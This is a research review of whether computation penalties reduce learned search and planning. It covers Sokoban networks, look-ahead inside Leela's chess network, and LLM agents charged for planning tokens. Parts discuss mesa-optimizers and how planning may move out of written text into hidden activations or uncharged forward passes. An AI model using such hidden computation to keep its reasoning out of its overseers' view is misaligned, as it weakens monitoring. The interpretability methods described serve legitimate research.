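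But the network does not seem to choose routes by how good their outcomes are. Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, and started the network with both almost complete. When each had two squares left, the network chose the longer route, whose activation was stronger on arrival. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter route had two, it chose the shorter route. The network normally prefers short routes because it completes them sooner, not because it compares their lengths.

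This could explain another of Bush and colleagues' results. In five levels they added a wall across the planned route during play, and the network found a new route every time. In five others they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the network switched to it in only three. A blocked route produces negative values that prune it. A complete route isn't pruned this way and suppresses competing routes, so a better one may never start to form.

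A network that chooses the first route to reach the goal can still be searching. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, extends all routes one step at a time and returns the first that reaches the goal, which is the shortest, without comparing finished routes. The DRC network similarly extends alternative routes, predicts whether walls will stop them and keeps one that connects. This is a limited form of search because the network evaluates routes mainly by whether they connect.

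The evidence for search over complete solutions is much weaker. Sokoban is difficult largely because the player must work out the order in which to move the boxes, and Taufeeque and colleagues say their account doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes. They also found that small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level, such as moving the player by one square, sometimes changed the chosen plan for the worse. In 2024 they had described a level on which the network tried indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target. A network that reliably compared the outcomes of complete solutions should not do this.

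Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. They argue that the path channels resemble a learned value function, because targets produce positive activation, obstacles produce negative activation, and both spread along the routes. They also say this value differs from the training reward because it omits the penalty for each step. The mesa-optimizer claim depends on whether a preference for connecting boxes to targets, spread across many kernels, counts as an objective represented inside the network, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not settle.

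### Which measurements could show less search

Most of the measurements in these studies would not show whether a ponder cost had reduced search in a DRC network, because they would give the same result for a network that represents and follows a plan without comparing alternatives.

| Measurement | What it detects | Could a network without search score highly? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan length and probe F1 | How much of its future behaviour the network represents | Yes |
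| Improvement per tick | Whether the network builds its plan gradually | Yes, by extending a single route |
| Causal effect | Whether the plan influences the moves | Yes |
| Pruning and competition | Whether one possible route replaces another | Unlikely |

Probe scores are the least informative evidence of whether a penalty reduced search. The ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has no memory, but a box-direction probe on its activations reached an F1 of 84.5%. If a ponder cost replaced search with fixed rules, the score might rise, because the moves of a network that follows rules could be easier to predict. A lower score would also be ambiguous, since Taufeeque and colleagues' smaller DRC(1,1) network scored 72.3% but still improved its plan during thinking steps.

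Researchers can learn more about how a network makes its plan by measuring how much the plan improves with each tick. If the full plan were present after the first tick and never changed, the network would not be searching over several ticks, though it might still be searching within a tick, from one layer to the next. The ResNet builds its plan across its layers in a single pass, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in DRC(9,1), which runs only one tick per move. Because a ponder cost on ticks doesn't count computation within a tick, researchers would have to read the plan after each layer as well as after each tick.

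Pruning comes closest to measuring search, because the network must have evaluated a route that it does not take. Researchers could use levels in which the most obvious route for a box is blocked some distance away, and record how often that route appears in the activations before another replaces it. If the correct route appeared from the start in a penalised network, the network might have learned a rule for such levels. If the obvious route appeared and was never replaced, the network might have lost the ability to evaluate alternatives, or stopped before the negative values could travel back.

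The number of pruned routes is not enough to tell whether the penalty reduced search, because a network that has learned to propose better routes will have fewer to reject even if it still searches. The intervention on negative values avoids part of this problem by testing what happens when the network does meet an obstacle. In the unpenalised network, making those values positive usually stopped the pruning. If the same change had no effect in a penalised network, it would probably not be using this mechanism.

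The connections that make routes compete can be measured from the weights alone. Taufeeque and colleagues did this for copies of their network saved during training. They compared how strongly each direction's channels reinforce themselves (*s*) with their effect on the channels for other directions (*c*), using

(*s* − *c*) / (|*s*| + |*c*|).

The result is +1 when channels reinforce themselves and suppress the others, and −1 in the opposite case. It rose from −1 to +1 by about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. The connections kept getting stronger after that, but the result was already at its maximum. For example, it is 1 when *s* = 0.5 and *c* = −0.2, and still 1 when both connections are ten times weaker. To find out whether a ponder cost weakened the competition, researchers would have to compare the values of *s* and *c* with and without it.

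These tests on path channels require finding the channels in each new network. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled them automatically in their four additional networks by how well each channel predicts future moves. On the network they had already labelled by hand, this method found the box and player channels with an F1 of 73.7%. A penalised network might store its routes in combinations of channels, which the method could miss. Failing to find competing routes would therefore be evidence of less search only if the same method could still find the route the network follows.

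## Look-ahead inside a chess network

The Sokoban networks can compute for longer when researchers give them extra ticks. Many other networks run each layer once and then answer, so they have no step count that a ponder cost could reduce. The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source chess engine, is one of these, and there is good evidence that it looks ahead. The chess studies show how to detect look-ahead in a single pass. They also show that a network can look ahead and still make a mistake that looking ahead should prevent. None of these studies applies a computation penalty.

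### One pass through fifteen layers

Leela normally plays by tree search, in which a conventional program builds a tree of possible continuations and uses the network to decide which branches to explore. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network without that program. The network receives one position and outputs a probability for every legal move. A slightly smaller Leela network playing this way has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings.

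The network runs all fifteen of its layers on every position, whether or not the position contains an immediate checkmate. This fixed depth limits computation but doesn't penalize it. Using the fifteenth layer adds no penalty to the training loss, so training doesn't discourage its use.

Leela's training is also relevant to the precomputation hypothesis because the network learns to predict how often a tree search would visit each move. This compresses the results of an external search into the weights. Training could do this by teaching the network rules about what good moves look like, or by producing a network that works out some of the moves' consequences itself.

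The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and attention heads pass information between squares. A move's final score depends only on the numbers at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes this family of networks, notes that this design suits studies of individual squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares where the pieces will land.

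### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues didn't expect Leela to look ahead in every position, since human players also judge many positions at a glance. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting both players'.

The researchers discarded puzzles in which a much smaller Leela network gave a substantial probability to any of the player's correct moves, because simple rules might be enough to solve those. They also discarded puzzles that the full network failed, because if it was looking ahead along a wrong line, they would not know which line to look for. Finally, they kept only puzzles in which the small network predicted the opponent's reply, so that there was only one likely continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

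This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually capturing the piece that just moved there.

### Patching one square at a time

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 (the letter gives the column and the number gives the row). Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The knight move gives away a piece, so it is good only because of the rook move that follows.

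Activation patching tests whether the network uses information about that follow-up. It needs a second version of the position with a small change that makes the knight move bad, which in this puzzle is a change on h6. Jenner and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. They run the network on the original position and record the log odds of the knight move, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability.
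2. They run it on the altered position and save all the activations.
3. They run it on the original position again, but at one square in one layer they replace the activations with the saved ones. The remaining layers run as usual.
4. They record how far the log odds of the knight move have fallen.

With 64 squares and fifteen layers, there are 960 places to patch. In early layers, patching h6 has the largest effect because the two inputs differ only on that square. In late layers, the largest effect comes from patching g6, the square the network uses to score the knight move. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important. The rook is still on d4 in the input position, so h4 matters because of a move that White has yet to make.

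The same pattern holds across the puzzles. Patching the landing square of the player's follow-up in layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the squares not involved in the change, the first move or the follow-up. These largest effects average 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. This baseline is demanding because it compares the effect of one square chosen in advance with the largest effect among about sixty others.

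The result depends heavily on the choice of altered positions. If a change put an enemy pawn where it could capture the knight, a crude rule would be enough to reject the knight move, and patching would show where the network stores that rule. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated hundreds of small changes per puzzle and kept those that made the full network disfavor the correct move while hardly affecting the small network. As a result, the patch carries information that the small network's simpler rules mostly don't capture.

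### Heads that connect the two moves

Information about the follow-up has to reach the first move's landing square before it can affect the first move's score. One attention head, which Jenner and colleagues label L12H12, often carries it there. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. When they set only the weight from the follow-up square to the first move's landing square to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A fall of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

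Other heads trace how pieces move. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In the example, they would stop the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the rook's current square. The network could still represent the rook's move to h4, but not what the rook would attack from there. Blocking the heads for the matching piece in this way lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking heads for other pieces had little effect.

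The third line of evidence is a probe trained to predict where the follow-up move will land, given the first move's landing square. It was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random weights.

Together, these results are strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles. The evidence is weaker for the 17% of puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, most effects are smaller, and the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095. Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle. They say they did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search.

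### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles in the same network. Patching the landing square of the fifth move, which is the player's third, had a clear effect in most types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's landing square had a small effect, and a probe could predict that square only slightly better than chance, so seven moves seem to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

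The network looks ahead differently in different positions. L12H12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more in other lines. In some types of puzzle, no single head stands out. A network trained with a computation penalty might therefore still look ahead even if its L12H12 did nothing.

Probes can predict the landing squares of the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching those squares has no significant effect when they differ from the player's landing squares. One explanation is that the network represents the replies without using them much. Another, which Jenner and colleagues suggest for the first reply, is that erasing the opponent's best reply does not make the player's first move look any worse, so that move's log odds would not fall even if the network had taken the reply into account. A missing patching effect is therefore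 weak evidence that the network does not use a move.

Cruz also looked for alternative lines. He needed puzzles in which the network's preference was split between two first moves, each with a clear continuation, and the two lines' important squares did not overlap. Out of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified. Patching the square of either move's follow-up often made the network more likely to play the other first move.

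This is the closest that the Leela experiments come to making a network's favoured plan look bad and seeing whether it switches to its second choice. Switching alone proves little, because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1. Anything that lowers B's probability therefore raises the total for the other moves, even in a network that follows fixed rules. It is more informative that changing B's follow-up lowers B's probability. In a single pass, the network appears to use a separate follow-up for each of two candidate moves and then favour the stronger candidate.

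The evidence is still limited. The effects were smaller than with a single line, and the results Cruz plots come from groups of 36 to 111 puzzles. He says he cannot determine whether the network is truly planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They replaced its layers with approximations built from simpler, more readable features and traced which features affect each candidate move. The pathways for different moves were highly parallel, which supports the idea that the network processes candidate moves side by side. This matters for a penalty on depth because evaluating several candidates in the same layers takes no more layers than evaluating one.

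### Correct moves that later layers override

Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked what happens when it fails. They used a version of the logit lens, a method for reading a network's provisional answer after any layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the usual output stage. They then let the provisional answers play chess against each other:

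| Answer read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

The answers improve quickly at first, hardly at all through the middle layers, and then sharply from about layer 12. But in many puzzles, a middle or late layer ranks the winning move first and the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. In one, the winning queen sacrifice has a probability of 57% after layer 13 but 36.0% after the last layer, just behind a quiet pawn move at 36.1%.

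They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also kept only puzzles where the network found the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, so it could evidently handle the rest of the line. In 87% of these puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network plays a quiet move instead.

A provisional answer can be right without look-ahead. The queen sacrifice was already the top choice after layer 0, with 63%, probably because it captures a piece and gives check. More than three quarters of the solutions to forgotten puzzles are checks, and a similar share are captures, so early layers that favour such moves will often be right by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore had to test whether look-ahead contributed to the correct answers.

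They repeated all three analyses on the forgotten puzzles. The network still gives the correct move some probability in these puzzles, even though it doesn't choose it, and patching the follow-up square again had an unusually large effect on that move. In 86% of the puzzles they could test, the effect exceeded the 95th percentile of effects from the same patch on a random square. Setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, as it had in solved ones. Probes predicted the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

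They also checked whether the correct provisional answer depended on this information. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move was still ranked first after layer 13, and cut the links that carry information from the follow-up square:

| What they cut | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead link in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All other links in L12H12 | 9.8% |
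| The look-ahead links in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The most active other link in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

Look-ahead was therefore necessary for the provisional answer in a large minority of these puzzles. The true share is probably higher, because the information can take other routes. Simpler rules may have been enough for the remaining puzzles.

### What pushes the correct move aside

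Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safe play. They scored moves with hand-written measures from an older chess engine, such as the safety of the player's own king, and found that late layers increasingly favour moves that reduce danger. This preference is sensible in ordinary games, but it can steer the network away from the correct move in puzzles whose solution is a sacrifice.

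To test the explanation, researchers shifted the activations at layer 13 in the direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed. Random shifts helped much less.

With the same shift, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so the shift does more than restore answers the network had already found. Making a network bolder should help on any set of puzzles where bold moves tend to be correct. The experiment is good evidence that caution makes the network fail these puzzles, but it is weaker evidence about how the network found the correct moves.

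Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the tree search that generates Leela's training targets, and the search gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. The training objective would therefore have rewarded the correct move over the cautious one, so the error comes from what the network learned. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but analysed the causes in only one.

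Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in BT4. White can give checkmate in one move by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They attribute this to features that overstate a defensive concern about one of the pawns. This is a single position, but they used a different method and a different network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) conjectures that further training on the results of games would restore suppressed moves like these, because it would reward winning instead of agreement with a search.

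### Why a missed tactic does not show missing look-ahead

When the network fails a forgotten puzzle, it makes a look-ahead-dependent error. Even then, it often has the relevant information about later moves and uses it to raise the correct move's probability. The error therefore shows that look-ahead did not decide the move, but the network may still have looked ahead.

The figures for the general set imply that an earlier layer had found the solution to about 450 of the roughly 1,140 puzzles Leela failed, and that no layer had found the solution to the other 690. Counting every failure as a lack of look-ahead could therefore exaggerate the deficit considerably.

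If a penalised network misses more tactics than a matched network trained without the penalty, the penalty may have removed look-ahead, or it may have left look-ahead intact and strengthened a competing heuristic. Patching can help distinguish these cases. If patching the follow-up square still lowers the log odds of the correct move much more than patching other squares does, information about the follow-up still reaches the output. Similarly, when a Sokoban network pushes boxes onto targets too early, its activations may still contain a route that would have prevented the error.

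### Charging for depth

A ponder cost must penalize some form of computation that the network can reduce. In a network like Leela's, the natural choice is the number of layers it runs before answering. Researchers could add a halting output after every layer, let the network exit early, and penalize it by τ for each layer it uses.

The Leela results suggest that such a penalty would put look-ahead at risk. Information about the follow-up is most important around layers 10 and 11, and head L12H12 passes it on in layer 12, the thirteenth of the fifteen. A network that exited after ten layers would reduce its penalty by 5τ but would not run that head. To keep looking ahead, it would have to learn to do the same work earlier. Longer lines may be especially vulnerable if the network needs several layers to trace them, but it could still compare several short lines because it can do so in parallel.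 A depth penalty might then shorten look-ahead without removing search.

The table of Elo ratings gives a rough idea of how much strength the existing network would lose by exiting early. Removing only the last layer lowers its rating by about 600 points, which by the usual Elo formula means the full network would score about 97% against the shortened one. Leela's training never scored its provisional answers, so a network trained to exit early would probably lose less.

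An early exit can also cause tactical errors or prevent them. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, it still prefers a quiet rook move after layer 12, giving it 52% against 28% for the sacrifice. Exiting there would produce the wrong move, just before the sacrifice becomes its top choice. In the queen-sacrifice puzzle, where Leela finds the solution and then drops it, exiting one layer early would produce the right move. A mildly penalised network could therefore solve some puzzles that need look-ahead more often than its unpenalised counterpart, without looking ahead any better.

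Using deeper layers does not necessarily mean looking further ahead. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players at a rating given as input. He removed each attention head in turn, measured how much a move's score changed, and used these changes to calculate the average depth of the heads that mattered. When he raised the rating from 700 to 2500 without changing any weights, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper for knight forks, in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once.

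The average also moved deeper for quiet moves and for outright blunders. If the extra depth served mainly to look further ahead, the shift should have been larger for checkmates in three moves than for checkmates in one, but Litman found no clear difference. A penalty on depth could therefore weaken many chess skills at once. To attribute a drop in skill to reduced look-ahead, researchers would also need to test the network on puzzles it can solve without looking ahead.

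### Measurements that carry over

Thinking steps have no direct equivalent in a network that runs each layer once. If the network has early exits, researchers could force it to continue through its remaining layers and see whether it solves more puzzles. The result would be hard to interpret because the later layers may have received little training and, in a network like Leela, could override a correct answer. Extra depth could therefore lower the success rate even if look-ahead worked well.

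Patching carries over better because it needs only a pair of positions and access to the activations. Both networks should receive the same pairs. Selecting puzzles separately for each network by what it solves, as Jenner and colleagues did for one network, might give the penalised network an easier set. The comparison should also use puzzles in which both networks give the correct move a similar initial probability, because a smaller effect need not mean less look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues found somewhat smaller effects in forgotten puzzles and attribute this to the correct move's lower initial probability.

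The experiments on individual heads would have to be redone from scratch, since a different network may do the same work in other heads or layers. Cruz's test with two candidate lines is more relevant to the search hypothesis than any test on a single line. It is also the hardest to repeat, because the puzzles must suit both networks, and only 609 out of four million suited one network.

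## Language-model agents charged for planning tokens

A language model can write out its plans, which makes its planning much easier to count than a chess network's. Researchers can penalize each token of a plan without penalizing the rest of the model's output. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) compared agents trained with no penalty and with two different penalties. The penalized agents wrote fewer and shorter plans, but their scores hardly changed. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to plan without writing, in which case the penalty would have moved planning into computation it didn't cover. Their measurements also fit other explanations, and they did not run the tests that would distinguish between them.

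### How an agent chooses to write a plan

The agents play Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The player gathers food, wood, stone and ore, makes tools and fights monsters, and earns rewards for reaching any of 22 achievements. On every turn the agent reads a text description of its surroundings and replies with one of 17 actions. An agent's normalized score is the share of the maximum reward it earns.

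Before naming an action, the agent may write a plan between two markers. The plan stays in the agent's input on later turns until a new plan replaces it. The rest of the input consists of the agent's instructions and a history of at most 16 observations. A single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writes the plans and names the actions, and it chooses to plan by starting its reply with the plan marker.

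Paglieri and colleagues define the planning advantage as

(expected future reward with the new plan) − (expected future reward with the old plan).

A new plan is worth writing when this difference exceeds its cost. The agent never calculates the difference. Instead, reinforcement learning adjusts the model to maximise the total over all turns of

task reward − *k* × (number of tokens in the new plan),

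where *k* is the price per token and the second term is zero on turns without a new plan. This is a ponder cost that counts plan tokens instead of ticks.

Planning can also do harm, because an agent that keeps changing its plan may never finish anything. Without further training, the larger model Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.343 in Crafter when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every fourth turn and 0.349 when it planned every turn. In a second environment, where the agent searches for a target in a partly visible graph, the agent that always planned retraced its steps most often. Some planning is therefore wasteful even when planning tokens aren't penalized, and a penalty that removed only this planning would not lower the score.

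The 8B agents learned in two stages. They first imitated 1,024 games that the 70B model had played while planning every two to twelve turns, and then trained by reinforcement learning. Comparison agents imitated the same actions with the plans left out. The agents that could write plans scored higher, but only if they had seen examples first:

| Training | Never writes plans | May write plans |
|---|---|---|
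| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

### Fewer plans and similar scores

Paglieri and colleagues trained agents with no penalty, with a penalty of 0.001 per planning token, and with one of 0.005. A 60-token plan therefore incurs a total penalty of 0, 0.06 or 0.30. The penalised agents came to plan less often and in fewer words, and the higher penalty had the larger effect. The normalized score was "largely unaffected".

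It is hard to tell how well the evidence supports that phrase, because the account of this experiment omits the number of training runs for each penalty, the scores and the margin of error. Elsewhere, Paglieri and colleagues test agents on 100 random seeds and report standard errors, but playing 100 games with one trained agent does not show how much the result would change if they trained the agent again. The whole benefit of being able to write plans, after both stages of training, is 0.089. If the scores of identically trained agents typically differed by 0.05, a comparison with one run per penalty could easily miss a loss of half that benefit.

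Agents trained without a token penalty also planned less often and more briefly as training went on, so the penalty does not explain the whole fall in planning. Planning frequency also depended on the strength of the term that keeps the agent close to its behaviour before reinforcement learning. When this term was weak, agents tended to write only one plan, at the start of the game. In early experiments, penalties on frequent planning, long replies and invalid actions often made agents stop planning altogether. To isolate the effect of the token penalty, one has to compare each penalised agent with an unpenalised one at the same point in training.

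A rough calculation shows why the stable score is surprising. The fully trained planning agent wrote about 1,714 tokens on average, 836 more than the agent that never planned. It also scored 0.089 higher, which is about two of the 22 achievements. If an achievement earns one point, the agent would lose about 0.8 points for the extra writing at the lower penalty and 4.2 at the higher one, so the writing would be worthwhile only at the lower penalty. Some of the extra tokens are probably actions, because an agent that survives longer takes more turns. At the higher penalty, an agent that needed all this writing should therefore have cut it and lost much of its advantage.

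The agents could most simply avoid the loss by writing better plans. A plan stays in the input until the agent replaces it, so a plan of about ten tokens, such as "find iron, then return to the furnace", can guide dozens of turns. The penalised agents planned less, but they are not reported to have stopped. A few short plans may have guided them nearly as well as many long ones, with no change in how the agents used them.

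### Internalized planning and its rivals

Paglieri and colleagues favour a different explanation. They suggest that with enough training, agents internalize planning, so that much of the strategy becomes implicit in the policy (the mapping from what the agent sees to what it does) and the agent relies less on written plans. Taken strictly, this means the agent still works out a sequence of future actions, but does so in its activations rather than in writing.

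A rival explanation is that the plans had stopped affecting the agent's actions. The agent may have learned to choose actions from the observation alone, and kept writing plans because it had imitated games that contained them. The penalty would then have removed only unused text, and the penalised and unpenalised agents would choose actions in the same way.

The other rival explanation is that the policy had learned heuristics that need no plan, such as "if food is low and a cow is near, approach the cow". Written plans may have helped the agent find good strategies early in training, and later training may then have fixed those strategies as rules. This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues predicted for a penalty on running time. The word "implicit" covers both this possibility and hidden planning, although only hidden planning involves planning at run time.

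The explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Planning moved into the activations | Plans had stopped mattering | Heuristics replaced planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid plans | The penalised agent loses little, the unpenalised agent may lose more | Neither agent loses anything | The penalised agent loses little in familiar situations |
| Force plans | Little gain | No change, even if the plan is a bad one | Little gain in familiar situations, more in new ones |
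| Use new kinds of level | The agent copes without writing | Writing makes no difference, however well the agent does | The score drops, and forced plans may recover some of it |
| Supply filler tokens | Possible gain on hard decisions | No change when filler replaces a plan | No gain |
| Probe for future actions | Later actions are readable, and changing them changes behaviour | The two agents look alike | Little beyond what the observation already predicts |

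Paglieri and colleagues report none of these tests on the penalised agents. Their agent that never plans was trained without plans, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent that learned to plan is prevented from planning. Its score of 0.298 is still a useful reference point. Researchers could block the plan marker in the agent that scores 0.387. A score near 0.387 would mean that its plans were unnecessary at run time, while a score near 0.298 would mean that they supplied most of its advantage. Removing plans could also disrupt an agent trained with them in its input, so a second version of the test should leave an old or irrelevant plan in place.

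In the closest thing to a test with forced plans, people wrote plans for the agent trained by imitation and reinforcement learning. With their help, it found a diamond and completed the game, which no agent managed alone, though the successful game came after about 20 attempts. This agent's actions clearly can depend on the text of a plan. Its own plans may still have less influence, because they may describe only what it would do anyway. In a sample of the agent's plans judged by another language model, the agent completed 20% within 15 turns and dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as meeting a monster. It neither finished the remaining 39% or so in that time nor had a good reason to replace them. Swapping in a plan from a different game would test more directly how closely the agent follows what it has written.

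Crafter generates its maps, so the agent is already used to new levels. A harder test would change the rules and explain the change in the instructions. For instance, an iron pickaxe might require a second table instead of a furnace. An agent that plans, whether in written tokens or in its activations, could use the new recipe, while an agent with a fixed rule would keep looking for a furnace.

As in the Sokoban studies, a probe on the activations would have to beat a baseline, which here is a probe on the observation text. A hidden plan should also persist for several turns. If the activations point to iron, then water, then iron again over three turns while the surroundings stay the same, the agent probably has no plan that covers all three turns.

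### What a model can do without writing

Internalized planning has to fit into forward passes that the agent makes anyway. A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers, and it produces one token. The penalty in Crafter applies only to plan tokens, not to the passes that read the observations and produce the action. Similarly, the Sokoban networks that were penalized for waiting were not penalized for the ticks between moves.

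Filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens such as a row of numbers that researchers place between a question and its answer, give some idea of how much a model can do in this free space. At each filler token, the model can compute something from the preceding text, then use the results through attention when it produces the answer. A commenter at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that filler before the question would be useless, because the computation at each token can't use any text that comes later.

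According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler tokens on common question-answering and maths benchmarks, though this did not rule out a benefit in larger models. Some later models do benefit. In December 2025, Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* described a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer fairly easy competition maths problems immediately. Filler raised its success rate from 45% to 51%, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect. However, a commenter at Redwood Research found no significant gain for DeepSeek v3.

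Filler tokens add parallel computation but no extra sequential steps. All the filler positions pass through the same layers, whereas each word of a written plan goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can build on it. A model could therefore use filler to consider several short options at once, much as the chess network handles two candidate moves in one pass, but not to carry out a long chain of steps that each need the previous result.

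This also makes a negative result in Crafter hard to interpret. The agent already reads a long prompt, with up to 16 observations, and can compute at every position in it. Another 50 filler tokens may add very little to that computation, so even an agent that plans in its activations might gain nothing from them.

Tests of models that answer without writing out their reasoning suggest an upper limit on how hard a problem they can solve this way. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* estimates that, without chain of thought (CoT, reasoning written before the answer), Opus 4.5 can solve half of the maths problems that take a typical competition entrant about 3.5 minutes, and that this time had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, so the figure is approximate.

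A broader study from June 2026, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, found a slower trend, with a doubling time about twice the 182 days an earlier study found for software tasks with written reasoning. It attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a single pass. Some of its questions test recall, so part of what it measures may not be reasoning.

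These results make it plausible that an advanced model penalized for writing could move a short plan into its forward passes, though moving a long one would be much harder. They are weak evidence about an 8B model, which has far less capacity than Opus 4.5. The same 8B model, before any further training, did worse in Crafter the more it planned, and never planning hurt it less than it hurt the 70B model. Paglieri and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the graph search with no plans than with frequent ones, and they suspect that a stronger model finds this task simple enough to do without planning. A model that succeeds without a written plan may therefore not have needed a plan at all, even an internal one.

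A model such as Llama has a fixed number of layers and applies them once per token, so an agent that writes fewer tokens in the same number of turns computes less in total. This holds even if the agent moves its planning from written tokens into its layers, because it was already running those layers. The loophole in Adaptive Computation Time is different, because Graves's networks ran for many more steps than they were penalized for.

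### Length penalties on other reasoning

*How should LLM agents spend their test time compute* describes Rational Metareasoning, a method that penalises unnecessary reasoning during training and rewards extra steps only when they improve the expected accuracy enough. Models trained this way to reason about questions generated 20–37% fewer tokens and did about as well on their tasks, similar to the result in the game Crafter. Again, it is unclear whether training cut useless text or taught the models to do the same reasoning without writing it out.

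A model whose weights cannot change helps to separate these possibilities. In *Learning to Ponder*, He and Tang (2025) froze a language model and trained only a small controller, with at most a million parameters. The controller reads the model's activations and either lets the model answer or adds a fixed vector to them. The vector came from comparing activations for prompts that ask for step-by-step thinking with activations for prompts that ask for a direct answer. The controller's reward falls as computation increases, including the hidden steps that add the vector. They report 30–50% fewer tokens on maths and science questions, with the same or better accuracy.

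Training could not have added new planning or heuristics to the frozen model, so much of the saving on such questions probably comes from using existing abilities more efficiently. The added vectors may also trigger reasoning that the model could already do internally, though the controller is penalized for those steps. The comparison makes internalization less necessary to explain the Crafter result but doesn't rule it out, because Paglieri and colleagues did train their model's behaviour, and a survival game is quite different from a set of maths questions.

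Researchers could run a similar control in Crafter by freezing the model after the imitation stage and training only a small controller that decides when the model may write a plan, under the same three planning penalties. If the score did not drop as planning decreased, better timing would be enough to explain the result. If the score was maintained only when the whole model could learn, something in the model must have changed to make up for the missing plans.

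### Hidden steps that a token charge would miss

Some newer language models can do extra computation without writing any tokens, so a charge for written tokens leaves much more of their computation uncharged. In *PonderLM-3*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a model that can take up to three hidden steps before it produces each token. In a hidden step, the model feeds its last layer's activations back in as input, which adds depth that filler tokens do not.

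A small part of the network, the router, assigns a probability to each possible number of steps. The model runs each step unless the total probability of that many steps or more is below 0.0001. Like Wu and colleagues' looped models, it can therefore run more steps than the average. For example, if the probabilities of zero, one, two and three steps are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.4 steps, but the model runs two.

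Training penalizes late steps, and the penalty grows as the answers from earlier steps improve. A model with 410 million parameters trained this way used 8.86 billion operations per token, compared with 9.84 billion for a model that always takes three steps. By the formula that Li and colleagues use, that is about 2.6 hidden steps instead of 3. The penalized model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 46.4%, against 46.0% for the three-step model, when the prompt included five examples, and 45.0% against 45.7% with no examples.

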